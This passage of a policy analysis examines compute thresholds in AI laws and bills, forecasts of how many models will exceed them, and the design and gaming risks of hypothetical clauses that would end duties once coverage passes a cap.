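# AI compute rules that narrow or lapse when they cover too many developers

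## Training-compute thresholds and how many models they capture

Several laws and bills on artificial intelligence (AI) place extra duties on the companies that build the most powerful models. These duties can include publishing a safety plan, testing models for catastrophic risks or reporting accidents to the government. Lawmakers in the European Union and the United States mostly use the amount of computation used to train a model to decide which developers owe these duties. The statute sets a threshold, and models above it fall under the rule.

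The figure then stays fixed while computing gets cheaper and training budgets grow. A threshold that only one or two models had crossed when the legislature voted may have been crossed by dozens a few years later. Two designs would respond without a new vote. Under a coverage trigger, the duties would end, or continue for fewer developers, once the number of models or developers covered passed a cap written into the law. A relative threshold would stay a set distance below the largest training run to date and rise with it. No AI law in force appears to contain a coverage trigger, and the compute thresholds in the enacted laws described below are all fixed amounts. The case for either design depends on a forecast that the number of models or developers covered by a fixed threshold will grow fast, so that forecast should be examined first.

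### Compute as a first filter

A developer trains a model by repeatedly adjusting its numerical parameters against a large body of data. The model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each is one calculation on numbers that a computer stores with a movable decimal point. The similar terms FLOPS and FLOP/s mean operations per second, a measure of a chip's speed, but the thresholds below are totals. People write these totals as powers of ten, so 10^26 FLOP is ten times 10^25 FLOP, a difference of one order of magnitude. A chip that sustained 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations, and 50,000 such chips working together would take a little over three weeks.

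Kumar and Manning (2025), drawing on earlier work by Heim and Koessler, give the usual reasons for using training compute as the measure in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. It tends to rise with a model's capabilities and potential risks, and it is easier to quantify than the other inputs to AI development. That makes it useful as a first filter for picking out models that deserve scrutiny, which then has to establish whether any of them is dangerous. The filter can also work before a training run ends, since the developer already knows its hardware and schedule. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, accordingly covers a company that has only "initiated the training of" a model above its threshold.

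Compute and capability are only loosely related. Epoch AI, whose database is the source of the public counts discussed here, often has to estimate the compute of models whose developers do not disclose it, and one of its methods works backwards from test scores. Its researchers fit curves relating scores to compute on models with known figures, then tested the method by predicting each known model's compute from the others. The predictions missed by a factor of 2.2 on average. For the Chinese model DeepSeek-v2, the method estimated 4.6×10^24 FLOP when the true figure was 1.0×10^24. An error of that size is tolerable in a rule meant to separate models that differ by factors of ten or a hundred, but it can put a model just under the threshold on the wrong side of it.

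The link between training compute and performance also changes over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), quotes California Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed an earlier state bill, S.B. 1047, in 2024. He warned that focusing on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller models became just as dangerous. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, acknowledges in its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) that the FLOP needed to train a dangerous model may fall over time, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make more sense.

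### The thresholds now in law or proposed

The European Union chose the lower of the two common thresholds, 10^25 FLOP. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this counts as posing "systemic risk", and its provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since August 2025. Providers of general-purpose models above 10^23 FLOP have lighter duties on documentation and copyright, and the EU's AI Office can decide to place a model below 10^25 FLOP in the upper tier.

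American lawmakers mostly use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which CSIS traces to President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023. California's S.B. 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's S.B. 315 all use it, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists all three as enacted by October 2026. The California and New York laws also have a revenue threshold of at least $500 million in the previous year, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it appears only in the definition of a "large frontier developer". A company with less revenue that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP is still a frontier developer and still has the basic duties. CSIS describes the two laws less exactly, as covering only models whose developers met the revenue threshold.

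Anthropic's June 2026 framework, written mainly for the US federal government, covers developers that build models requiring more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The company has since circulated a draft federal bill among lawmakers, and *Politico* published the leaked text in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

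The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, defines a frontier model by the use of more than "10×26" operations of computing power, which read literally is 260. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office gives 10^26, clearly the intended figure. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification by the developer.

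Above that line the bill has three tiers. Any frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model and must report critical safety incidents. A "large" frontier developer must also publish and follow a safety framework and pay for an annual independent audit. A "very large" one must also retain a licensed outside organisation to assess its risk controls continuously. Revenue and spending over the preceding 36 months decide who is large and who is very large. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records the bill as H.R. 9925, which went to House committees on 23 July 2026. Representative Lori Trahan, an original sponsor, has since put forward a revised version. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted it on 4 December as one of three serious frontier bills, with the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Congress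 has passed none of them.

| Rule | Compute line | Money condition | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | 10^25 FLOP | None | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| California S.B. 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois S.B. 315 | 10^26 FLOP | $500 million of annual revenue, for the heavier duties (California and New York) | Enacted |
| Anthropic's framework | 10^25 FLOP | Over $500 million a year of AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Company proposal |
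| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text), all frontier developers | 10^26 FLOP | None | Bill, not passed |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | 10^26 FLOP | Over $50 million of revenue and at least $1 billion of AI development spending in 36 months | Bill, not passed |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | 10^26 FLOP | Over $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI development spending in 36 months | Bill, not passed |

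### Why a fixed line captures more models each year

In April 2025, Iyngkarran Kumar of the University of Edinburgh and Sam Manning of the Centre for the Governance of AI forecast how many released models would exceed training-compute thresholds through 2028. They started from the total computing power available for AI and worked down to individual models, rather than extending the trend in the count itself, because they considered total compute a strong constraint and fairly simple to forecast. Their data come from Epoch AI's database of notable models, which includes only models that have more than 1,000 citations, cost more than $1 million to train, have more than a million monthly users, set a new best result or have clear historical importance. They fitted their forecasting model to the 296 entries from 2017 to 2023 and left out 2024 because new models enter the database some months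 late.

The procedure first estimates how fast the compute stock grows. In the database, total training compute grew by a factor of 6.3 a year from 2017 to 2023. A 2024 forecast by Dean had compute for AI work growing by a factor of 3.4 a year, with the number of chips multiplying by 1.35 each year, chip efficiency by 1.65, and the share of the stock devoted to AI by 1.5. Kumar and Manning gave Dean's figure three times the weight of the historical one, which yields (3 × 3.4 + 6.3) ÷ 4, or a factor of about 4.1 a year. They call this weighting subjective and let the rate vary at random around 4.1 with a standard deviation of 0.5.

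Only part of that stock is used to train released models. The rest serves customers, runs experiments and generates data. Kumar and Manning assigned 40 per cent to training released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. They thought Dean's forecast of a drop to 20 per cent by the end of 2027 was too aggressive. Published estimates of the split differ widely, and in one model that Kumar and Manning cite, training accounts for 90 per cent of compute in 2024.

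Next they expressed the size of each year's largest training run as a share of all the training compute used that year. OpenAI's GPT-3 took 46 per cent of the 2020 total, and Google's Minerva took 15 per cent of the 2022 total. For 2025 to 2028 they drew the share from a distribution centred between 5 and 50 per cent and skewed towards the low end, because they expected more companies to compete at the largest scale. The share limits how many developers can train at that scale, to at most two if the largest run takes half of the year's training compute and at most twenty if it takes a twentieth.

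Kumar and Manning then divided the training compute among models of different sizes, assuming that the pattern from 2017 to 2023 would hold. In those years, each tenfold increase in model size came with a roughly tenfold increase (between 8 and 12.6 times) in the total compute used by models of that size. In 2023 the largest model was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5×10^25 FLOP, and all models together used 1.35×10^26 FLOP. Runs within one order of magnitude of Gemini Ultra accounted for 90 per cent of that total, and runs in the next order of magnitude down for 8.6 per cent. Kumar and Manning filled each size band with randomly drawn models until the band's compute ran out, counted the models above each threshold, and repeated this 1,000 times to obtain a median and a 90 per cent interval.

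The number of new models above a fixed threshold grows each year because the largest training run moves further above it. If models ten times as large receive ten times as much compute in total, every order of magnitude holds roughly the same number of models. Kumar and Manning's median is about fifteen new models a year within one order of magnitude of the largest run, and that number barely changes from 2025 to 2028. Growth of 4.1 times a year raises the whole distribution by about 0.6 of an order of magnitude, so each year should bring about nine more new models above the threshold than the year before (0.6 × 15). The median projections for 10^25 FLOP closely match this estimate, implying 22 new models in 2025, 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028.

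The cumulative total therefore rises by more models each year, but by a smaller percentage. The median count of models above 10^25 FLOP grows by a factor of 1.96 in 2025 and 1.41 in 2028. The table gives Kumar and Manning's medians for the end of each year, with the 90 per cent interval in parentheses.

| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | 0 |
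| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

A legislature that responded to a threshold covering too many models by raising it tenfold once would delay growth in the number covered by about two years. In the table, the median count above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2028 is 81, about the same as the 77 above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2026. Similarly, the 27 models above 10^27 FLOP in 2028 are close to the 24 above 10^26 FLOP two years earlier.

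Kumar and Manning tested the method by running it over 2020 to 2023 and comparing the results with the number of models that had appeared above 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. All twelve observed counts fell inside the 90 per cent intervals. In 2023, the database held 54 models above 10^23 FLOP against an interval of 36 to 128, 19 above 10^24 against 13 to 44, and four above 10^25 against zero to five. They regard this as considerable evidence that the forecast intervals will hold too, but it is weaker than that because four of the twelve observations are zeros for thresholds that no model had yet approached, several intervals span a factor of three or more, and the test years lie inside the period used to fit the model. The check does suggest that their way of turning a compute budget into a number of models is sound. It does not test the growth rate or the training share after 2024, which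 are the most uncertain inputs.

The actual counts may also be higher, because the database leaves out models that nobody found notable. This omission grows with distance from the frontier, the largest training runs of the day. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports that of at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23 FLOP by then, only 156 met the notability criteria. Kumar and Manning's median projection is three models above 10^28 FLOP by the end of 2028. That would put the EU's 10^25 threshold three orders of magnitude below the frontier, about where Epoch AI expects its data to cover only a fraction of models. The count of 165 for 2028 is therefore more likely to be too low than the 45 for 2025.

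Kumar and Manning give several reasons why their figures may exceed the number of models the law covers. Some developers release a model only in China or another jurisdiction, an image or video generator may not qualify as general-purpose AI, and the EU duties may not apply to models released before August 2025. The figures could also be too low, because a company that modifies someone else's model may take on duties of its own, and regulators have some power to change the thresholds.

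### Forecasts against counts

Epoch AI's forecast, published a month after Kumar and Manning's, uses a different method and reaches similar numbers. Its researchers projected the cost of the largest computing cluster, the FLOP that a dollar buys, the length of training runs, the number of notable models a year and the number trained near the frontier. If past trends continue, with the largest run growing 4.6 times a year, about 30 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. Kumar and Manning's median for the start of 2027 is 24. Both forecasts draw on the same database, so their agreement is less reassuring than it would be if they were independent. Even in Epoch AI's pessimistic case, where investment in the largest cluster stalls at about $30 billion and only three models a year come near the frontier, the count above 10^26 FLOP climbs from about 10 in 2027 to 61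 in 2030. In the optimistic case, it climbs from 80 to 528.

Counts of models above the 10^25 threshold have so far fit the projections. Kumar and Manning's projection of 23 for the end of 2024 is close to the 24 in Epoch AI's data, although they had set the size of that year's largest model by hand. Epoch AI's public list, whose newest entries date from mid-2025, names 33 models, and its researchers could not rule out another 22. Both 33 and 55 are compatible with a projection of 45 for the end of 2025.

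The number of models above 10^26 FLOP, the threshold that matters in the United States, is less clear. Kumar and Manning cited an estimate of two in April 2025. CSIS, drawing on Epoch AI's data as of May 2026, reported three (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5), with about fifteen more models between 10^25 and 10^26. On these figures, the forecast was running high. It had projected seven models by the end of 2025, with three at the bottom of its interval. To reach even the lower edge of the interval for the end of 2026, nine more models would have to cross the threshold between May and December.

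However, there are good reasons to distrust these figures. The three and fifteen models total 18, fewer than the 33 on the list from a year earlier. A cumulative count cannot shrink, so the two tallies must include different models. CSIS describes its source as tracking notable large models currently on the market, so it may leave out withdrawn models and those without a numerical estimate, of which the older list had eight. None of the three models above 10^26 FLOP is from Google or Anthropic, although the older list gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 a speculative 1.5×10^26 FLOP. CSIS also reports that Anthropic's Mythos, released to a restricted group in April 2026, alarmed the White House enough for it to briefly explore government review before release. Later estimates can also move a model across the 10^26 line, as with GPT-4.5, which the older list put at 6.4×10^25 FLOP.

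The public count of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP has most likely fallen behind because the leading developers disclose too little for outsiders to estimate their training compute. The forecast for this threshold is therefore neither confirmed nor refuted. The number of models above it is very likely rising, since training runs have been growing and the threshold has not changed, but public data cannot establish whether ten or thirty models exceed it at the end of 2026.

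### Developers and money conditions

The 33 models on Epoch AI's list come from twelve developers. OpenAI has eight, Google six and Anthropic five, together more than half the list. Inflection, Meta, Mistral, xAI and Zhipu AI have two each, and ByteDance, Huawei, NVIDIA and the Saudi oil company Aramco have one each. Companies that can afford one very large training run tend to do another, so the number of models grows faster than the number of developers.

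The burden depends on the number of developers for some duties and the number of models for others. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer needs one safety framework and one audit a year however many models it has, but a transparency report is due for every new or substantially modified frontier model. A regulator overseeing six companies and thirty models would read six audits a year and a growing number of model reports.

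Financial conditions shorten the list of developers further. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* puts the top tier of the FRONTIER Act at roughly five companies. Suppose, for illustration, that the same five stayed in that tier from 2026 to 2028 and trained two-thirds of the models that Kumar and Manning project above 10^26 FLOP. They would have trained 16 such models by the end of 2026, 31 by the end of 2027 and 54 by the end of 2028, while the number of companies under the heaviest duties stayed at five. The effect of a cap on coverage would therefore depend heavily on whether it counted models or developers. On the median projection, the number of models above 10^26 FLOP would exceed a cap of ten during 2026, whereas the number of developers in the top tier would have to roughly double to reach ten.

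The usual reason for revenue conditions, which Anthropic has given, is that duties should apply only to established developers of the most capable models, so as not to burden startups and smaller developers whose models pose little catastrophic risk. But revenue is a poor sign of what a company can build, because one with billions from investors and nothing to sell can still train frontier models. An earlier federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, counted a company as a frontier developer only if its gross revenue exceeded $50 million, so a company without sales would have had no duties under it. The FRONTIER Act closed this gap at its lowest tier, which has no revenue floor, and added a spending test at the higher tiers.

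The higher tiers of the FRONTIER Act require both revenue and spending, so a laboratory that spent $2 billion over 36 months and earned nothing would stay in the lowest tier. Anthropic's framework requires a developer to meet only one of its two tests, so it would fully cover the same laboratory if the laboratory spent more than $1 billion in any one year. The dollar figures also cover different periods, so they are not directly comparable. Spread evenly over 36 months, the Act's "large" tier requires about $17 million of revenue and $333 million of spending a year, both well below Anthropic's figures. The "very large" tier requires about $1.7 billion of revenue and $3.3 billion of spending a year.

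How a rule defines revenue can matter as much as the amount it sets. Epoch AI lists Aramco's Metabrain model at 1.1×10^25 FLOP. A gross revenue test would cover Aramco because of its oil income. Anthropic's test counts only AI revenue, so its framework would cover Aramco only if the company spent enough on AI research.

Some legislators have set a dollar threshold for the model instead of the company. California's vetoed S.B. 1047 would have covered models above 10^26 FLOP whose compute cost at least $100 million, and an early version of New York's RAISE Act used the same two thresholds. The cost threshold is the only fixed figure in these laws and bills that drifts towards covering fewer models as computing gets cheaper. Developers can then train larger models before the cost reaches $100 million, so the smallest run covered gets bigger each year without any change to the text.

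Conditions on a company's revenue or spending, by contrast, tend to cover more companies over time. Anthropic would adjust its $500 million threshold for inflation, but the AI business has been growing far faster than prices. Epoch AI estimates that investment in the largest training run has grown about threefold a year and that revenue has recently grown at a similar rate. A company with $20 million of AI revenue that grew at that rate would pass $500 million in its third year.

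## Clauses that end or narrow duties when coverage passes a set number

A coverage trigger reduces scrutiny when the number of models or developers past a compute threshold exceeds a set value. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote at Governor Newsom's request, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule with the opposite effect. It compares a quantity, such as training compute, with a set value and puts whoever surpasses that value under more scrutiny. Each developer decides whether to train a model above 10^26 FLOP, but the count for a coverage trigger depends on what all developers do. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, calls a compute threshold a "regulatory trigger", but that trigger starts duties for a single model.

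No AI bill, academic paper or think-tank proposal appears to contain a clause that ends or narrows duties once a rule covers more than a set number of developers. If one exists, it is most likely in the newest federal texts, such as the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act or the SAFE AI Act. Legislators and analysts have written several other kinds of clauses to keep rules from growing broader than intended.

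### Sunsets, indexing, reviews and discretion

A calendar sunset ends a rule on a fixed date, regardless of how many developers it covers. Dean W. Ball's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a draft federal statute, contains one. For three years after enactment, it would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that put new substantive obligations on how developers build, test or release models in four areas: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure mandates and mental health. The draft's own duties on developers have no end date. The main one would require any developer that, together with its affiliates, spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the preceding 36 months to publish a safety and security framework. The sunset therefore ends a protection for developers, who could face more obligations once the ban on state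 laws expires.

A June 2026 House discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had a similar time limit. It would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Even a sunset that did end developers' duties would not depend on how many models were covered. Duties that began in January 2026 and lasted three years would end at the start of 2029 whether 45 or 148 models then exceeded 10^26 FLOP, the ends of Kumar and Manning's 90 per cent interval.

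Annual indexing adjusts an amount of money each year by a published index, usually consumer prices. Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report* that the final draft of California's S.B. 1047 had an inflation adjustment but no other means of updating, and they urged the California expert group to recommend something stronger. Indexing changes the figure whether or not coverage has changed, and it does not affect a threshold stated in FLOP.

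A periodic review obliges an official to reconsider a threshold at set intervals but not to change it, while discretion to revise lets the official change the figure. President Biden's executive order, no longer in force, told the Secretary of Commerce to update its technical conditions "as needed on a regular basis". The EU AI Act has the European Commission amend the Act's figures when they no longer reflect the state of the art. A 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition of an advanced AI system, but the definition would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, the trade publication Biometric Update reported.

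The closest existing text to a coverage trigger is in the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House of Representatives bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced. An Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the bill's compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but could not lower them, so the power could only reduce coverage. The official would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the decision with its reasons. Any increase would take effect at least 180 days after publication. The new thresholds should cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest. The official would also have to consider the expected effect on covered companies, which is the only point at which the number of companies might affect the decision. Even if the bill covered 500 companies, the official would not have to raise a threshold,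 and no threshold would rise automatically at any number.

Analysts have proposed thresholds that change automatically, but have not tied them to the number of developers covered. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) distinguishes fixed thresholds, which regulators revise, from dynamic thresholds, which move automatically. Its examples of dynamic thresholds follow the training run that used the most compute. Epoch AI concluded from its own forecast that either the regulator would have to grow or the threshold would have to be dynamic, and did not suggest ending the duties.

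Weil and colleagues list three worries that keep updating clauses out of legislation: companies cannot plan around unpredictable changes, agencies may extend their powers too far, and agencies may lack the capacity to update the rules well. A coverage trigger would ease the worry about overreach, because it can only shrink the law, and it would need less expert judgment than a review of risk. But it would make planning harder, because a company knows the date of a calendar sunset years ahead, while the date on which the number of covered developers passes a cap depends on its competitors' releases.

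### The parts of a coverage trigger

The drafter has to choose what the cap counts, such as models or companies. Some duties create more work as the number of models grows, and others as the number of companies grows, so a law with both kinds of duty could set a separate cap for each.

A count of developers also needs a rule for affiliated companies, or a group with three laboratories would count three times. Ball treats two companies as affiliates if one holds 25 per cent or more of the other's voting interests, can appoint most of its governing body or otherwise exercises a controlling influence. The July version of the FRONTIER Act defines an affiliate by control "through an intermediary" and gives no percentage. Read literally, that might leave out a laboratory that its parent company owns directly. The bill uses the definition to add up revenue and spending, but in a coverage trigger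 the same gap could add developers to the count.

The period over which models are counted has a large effect on when the clause applies. A count of all models ever released never falls, so the clause will eventually take effect if companies keep releasing models, even at a rate of one a year. That count also includes models that nobody uses any more. A count of models released in the past twelve months can fall, and it better reflects the regulator's workload.

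Suppose a regulator can read 25 new model reports a year. Kumar and Manning's medians imply 17 new models above 10^26 FLOP in 2026, 23 in 2027 and 34 in 2028. If a rule capped coverage at 25 new models over the past twelve months, the count would exceed the cap during 2028, about when the regulator fell behind. A cap on all models to date could not reflect that yearly limit.

The clause also needs a counting date. The June 2026 discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, measured a developer's revenue over the previous calendar year, so a company's status would change at most once a year. The July bill looks back over 36 months and repeats the test on the first day of every month. A coverage trigger with monthly counts would respond faster, but a temporary peak in any month could set it off.

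Someone then has to certify the number. If duties end when the count exceeds the cap, the clause is self-executing and takes effect that day, even if no one has noticed. Developers rarely disclose training compute, so a company that stopped its audits because it believed the count had reached 51 would risk penalties if a court later found only 50. If duties end when an official publishes a count above the cap, everyone knows the date, but the official can keep the duties in place by not publishing. Weil and colleagues describe the same choice for clauses that exempt a single model, where the developer, an outside certifier or the regulator can decide that the conditions hold, and the exemption can be automatic or wait for a review.

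They also distinguish permanent exemptions from temporary ones. For a coverage trigger, the question is whether the duties return if the count falls. This question will arise if the rule counts recent models or developers, because companies merge, fail and stop training large models. A count of all models ever released cannot fall unless the regulator removes withdrawn models.

### Lapse, narrowing and a higher threshold

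When the count passes the cap, a rule could end the duties for everyone, keep them only for the largest models or developers, or keep them only above a higher compute threshold. Under Kumar and Manning's median projection, a cap of 50 models above 10^26 FLOP would be passed around the middle of February 2028, assuming that companies spread their releases evenly over the year. About a dozen of the 51 models released by then would exceed 10^27 FLOP, so they would stay covered if the threshold rose to that level.

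A full lapse ends the duties for all 51 models, including the dozen that used more than ten times the threshold, and for every later model, however large. The smallest and least expensive model in the group can trigger the lapse.

If the duties continue for the 50 largest models, the 51st release exempts only the smallest. If the regulator then repeats the ranking, the clause becomes a standing rule that covers the 50 largest models indefinitely, with each larger newcomer replacing the smallest model on the list. If the regulator ranks models only once, the 50 largest models of February 2028 would stay covered as they aged, while a model ten times as large released in March would not be covered. Ranking developers instead of models would lessen the problem, since a listed company would remain responsible for its new models, but a new company could train the largest model in the world and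 have no duties.

Raising the compute threshold until 50 models remain gives the same result on the first day as the frozen list, because the new threshold falls just above the smallest model. Unlike the list, it covers later models and new companies, but the next model above the threshold brings the count back to 51. At the median rate for 2028 of 34 new models a year, the threshold would have to rise about every eleven days.

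A workable version would raise the threshold far enough to leave well under 50 models above it. If the target were 25, the new threshold would be about 4×10^26 FLOP in February 2028, based on interpolation between the projected counts at 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP. More than 50 models would exceed that threshold about a year later, and it would rise again. A lower target makes the increases less frequent and exempts more models each time. A developer planning a training run would at least know the threshold in force, whereas its place in a ranking would depend on the size of its competitors' runs.

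None of these changes makes the exempted models safer. As *Training Compute Thresholds* explains, cheaper computing lets more companies reach a given threshold but doesn't change the risk from a model above it. Regulators who raise the threshold to reduce the burden therefore accept more risk. With a lapse, they accept it for all models at once, and with the other two designs, they accept it for the smallest models first.

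### An illustrative clause and its results

The following clause is an illustration, not taken from any bill. It uses the simplest choices: all models to date, an official count and a full lapse. The 180-day delay comes from the FRONTIER Act.

> (a) On the first day of each month, the Secretary shall publish the number of models released to date that developers trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.
>
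> (b) If the published number exceeds 50, the duties in this Act end for all developers 180 days after publication.

The low and high projections follow the bottom and top ends of Kumar and Manning's 90 per cent interval. This is a simplification, since the real count could be near the top of the interval one year and near the middle the next.

Depending on how fast the count grows, the same cap could end the duties less than a year after December 2026 or leave them in force for more than two. On the high projection, the count rises from 38 at the end of 2026 to 81 at the end of 2027. The 51st model arrives in April 2027, the Secretary publishes the number on 1 May, and the duties end on 28 October. On the median projection, the count is 47 at the end of 2027 and passes 50 in February 2028. The duties end on 28 August 2028, when the count is about 69. On the low projection, the count is 45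 at the end of 2028, and the duties continue into 2029.

Doubling the cap to 100 would delay the median date by about eighteen months, to the middle of 2029. That estimate assumes that counts above 10^26 FLOP trail counts above 10^25 FLOP by about two years, as they do in the projections. In Epoch AI's separate forecast, the median count passes the original cap of 50 earlier, during 2027, rising from about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP at the start of that year to 80 by 2028. The forecast's pessimistic case reaches 50 before 2030.

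With the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the number of models would exceed a cap of 50 much sooner. The high projection passes 50 in 2025, the median passes it in March 2026, and the low projection reaches 51 at the end of 2026. If a legislature enacted this version in December 2026, the duties would most likely end 180 days after the first count.

Much of this reverses if the clause counts only models released in the past twelve months. The median projection for 2028 is 48 new models above 10^25 FLOP, still under the cap of 50, although the total to date is 165 by then. Above 10^26 FLOP, the median is 34 new models in 2028. A legislature that chose 50 with yearly work in mind but wrote "released to date" into the clause would end the duties years earlier than it intended.

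Neither forecast covers developers, so estimating their number requires a further assumption. Epoch AI lists a forecast of developers as future work. Its 2025 list has 33 models from twelve developers, or 2.75 models per developer. If that ratio stays the same, the median forecast of 81 models above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2028 implies about 29 developers, and the clause does not take effect. Above 10^25 FLOP, the median implies about 43 developers at the end of 2027 and 60 a year later, so the count passes the cap in 2028 instead of early 2026.

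These are probably overestimates, because established developers keep adding models. If the ratio rose to five models per developer, 165 models above 10^25 FLOP would mean only 33 developers. The table shows the year each version passes a cap of 50. For versions that stay within the cap through 2028, the end-of-2028 count is in parentheses.

| What the clause counts | Threshold | Low projection | Median | High projection |
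|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models released to date | 10^26 FLOP | Not by end of 2028 (45) | 2028 | 2027 |
| Models released to date | 10^25 FLOP | 2026 | 2026 | 2025 |
| Models released in the past 12 months | 10^26 FLOP | Not by end of 2028 (18) | Not by end of 2028 (34) | 2028 |
| Models released in the past 12 months | 10^25 FLOP | Not by end of 2028 (27) | Not by end of 2028 (48) | 2026 |
| Developers to date, at 2.75 models each | 10^26 FLOP | Not by end of 2028 (16) | Not by end of 2028 (29) | 2028 |
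| Developers to date, at 2.75 models each | 10^25 FLOP | Not by end of 2028 (37) | 2028 | 2027 |

An official count would rest on what developers reported, and it could differ widely from the table in either direction.

### The fifty-first model

Under the illustrative clause, one release can end every developer's duties, and a company that wants to escape them can make that release itself. A run of 10^26 FLOP would cost roughly $43 million at the start of 2028. Epoch AI's baseline chip, Nvidia's H100, performs up to about 10^15 operations a second and achieves 20 to 60 per cent of that in practice. At 40 per cent, the run takes about 70 million chip-hours, which would have cost about $140 million in mid-2023 at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. The 2028 estimate applies Epoch AI's projection that a dollar will buy about 1.3 times as much computation each year.

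The median count at that point is 47, so four extra models, costing about $170 million in total, would take it past the cap. A developer in the top tier of the FRONTIER Act has spent at least $10 billion on AI in the preceding 36 months. Four models of no commercial value would add less than 2 per cent to that spending.

If the duties instead continued for the 50 largest models, the same releases would achieve almost nothing, because the extra models just above 10^26 FLOP would be among the smallest and the regulator would drop them first. Raising the threshold until 50 models remained would have a similar effect. But if the regulator cut the list to 25 models once the count passed 50, pushing the count from 47 to 51 would free 26 models at once, so companies with models near the bottom of the range would again have a reason to inflate the count.

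### A merger that brings the count back under the cap

Suppose the clause counts developers, grouped by ownership, and the Secretary publishes a count of 51 on 1 March. In June, two of the 51 merge. The illustrative clause does not provide for this, so the duties still end in August even though only 50 developers remain. A drafter could also require the count to exceed 50 on the last day of the delay, but companies would then spend up to six months preparing for a change that a single merger could cancel.

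If a clause restored the duties whenever the count fell, one merger would bring them back and one new developer would end them again. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a company that becomes a large developer after the Act's first anniversary has 90 days to publish a safety framework and arrange an audit. The 90 days run from when the company first qualifies, so a clause that restored the duties would need its own grace period for each return. Setting a lower threshold for restoring the duties than for ending them would reduce the switching. If duties ended above 50 developers and returned only below 40, the count would have to fall by at least twelve from 51 to restore them.

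Ranking has an odder effect, since a developer can acquire duties because of a merger it had no part in. If the duties apply to the 50 largest developers and two of them merge, the merged company takes one place and the company ranked 51st takes on the full set of duties.

A group could also try to raise the count by selling most of a laboratory and keeping 24 per cent of the votes, just under Ball's limit. Whether the laboratory then counted separately would depend on the vaguer part of his test, which covers controlling influence.

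### A flood of fine-tuned versions

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model, usually with a small fraction of the original compute. The illustrative clause does not specify whether an adapted version is a new model. If the original compute counts towards the version's total, a company that adapts and releases someone else's 10^26 FLOP model has released another model above the threshold. If a developer published the numerical parameters of such a model for anyone to download, 50 companies could release adapted versions within weeks. The count would rise from 1 to 51, and the duties would end for everyone after a single large training run.

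The two House texts word this differently. Under the June draft, a model's total includes fine-tuning that "the developer of such model applies to such model", which suggests one model whose total grows. The July bill adds the compute of the original training run to that of any modification the developer "applies to a preceding foundation model". This can be read to mean that the adapted version is a separate model whose total includes the first model's compute.

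The forecasts do not help here, because Epoch AI counts a base model and everything built on it as one. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are a single entry because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. A coverage trigger could adopt the same convention and count only training runs that start from scratch. A developer could then train one base model and sell many heavily retrained versions, each with its own safety questions, without raising the count. Epoch AI acknowledges that some of these variants could be significant in their own right. As a compromise, the trigger could count an adapted version only if the added training alone exceeded the compute threshold.

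Counting developers raises the same problem. Under Ball's definitions, anyone who fine-tunes a model is the developer of the adapted version, so a count of all developers would include every small firm and hobbyist that did so, and would pass almost any cap at once. His framework duty applies only to developers that spent $1 billion in 36 months, so a coverage trigger attached to that duty would have to count only those companies.

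## Thresholds pegged to the largest training run

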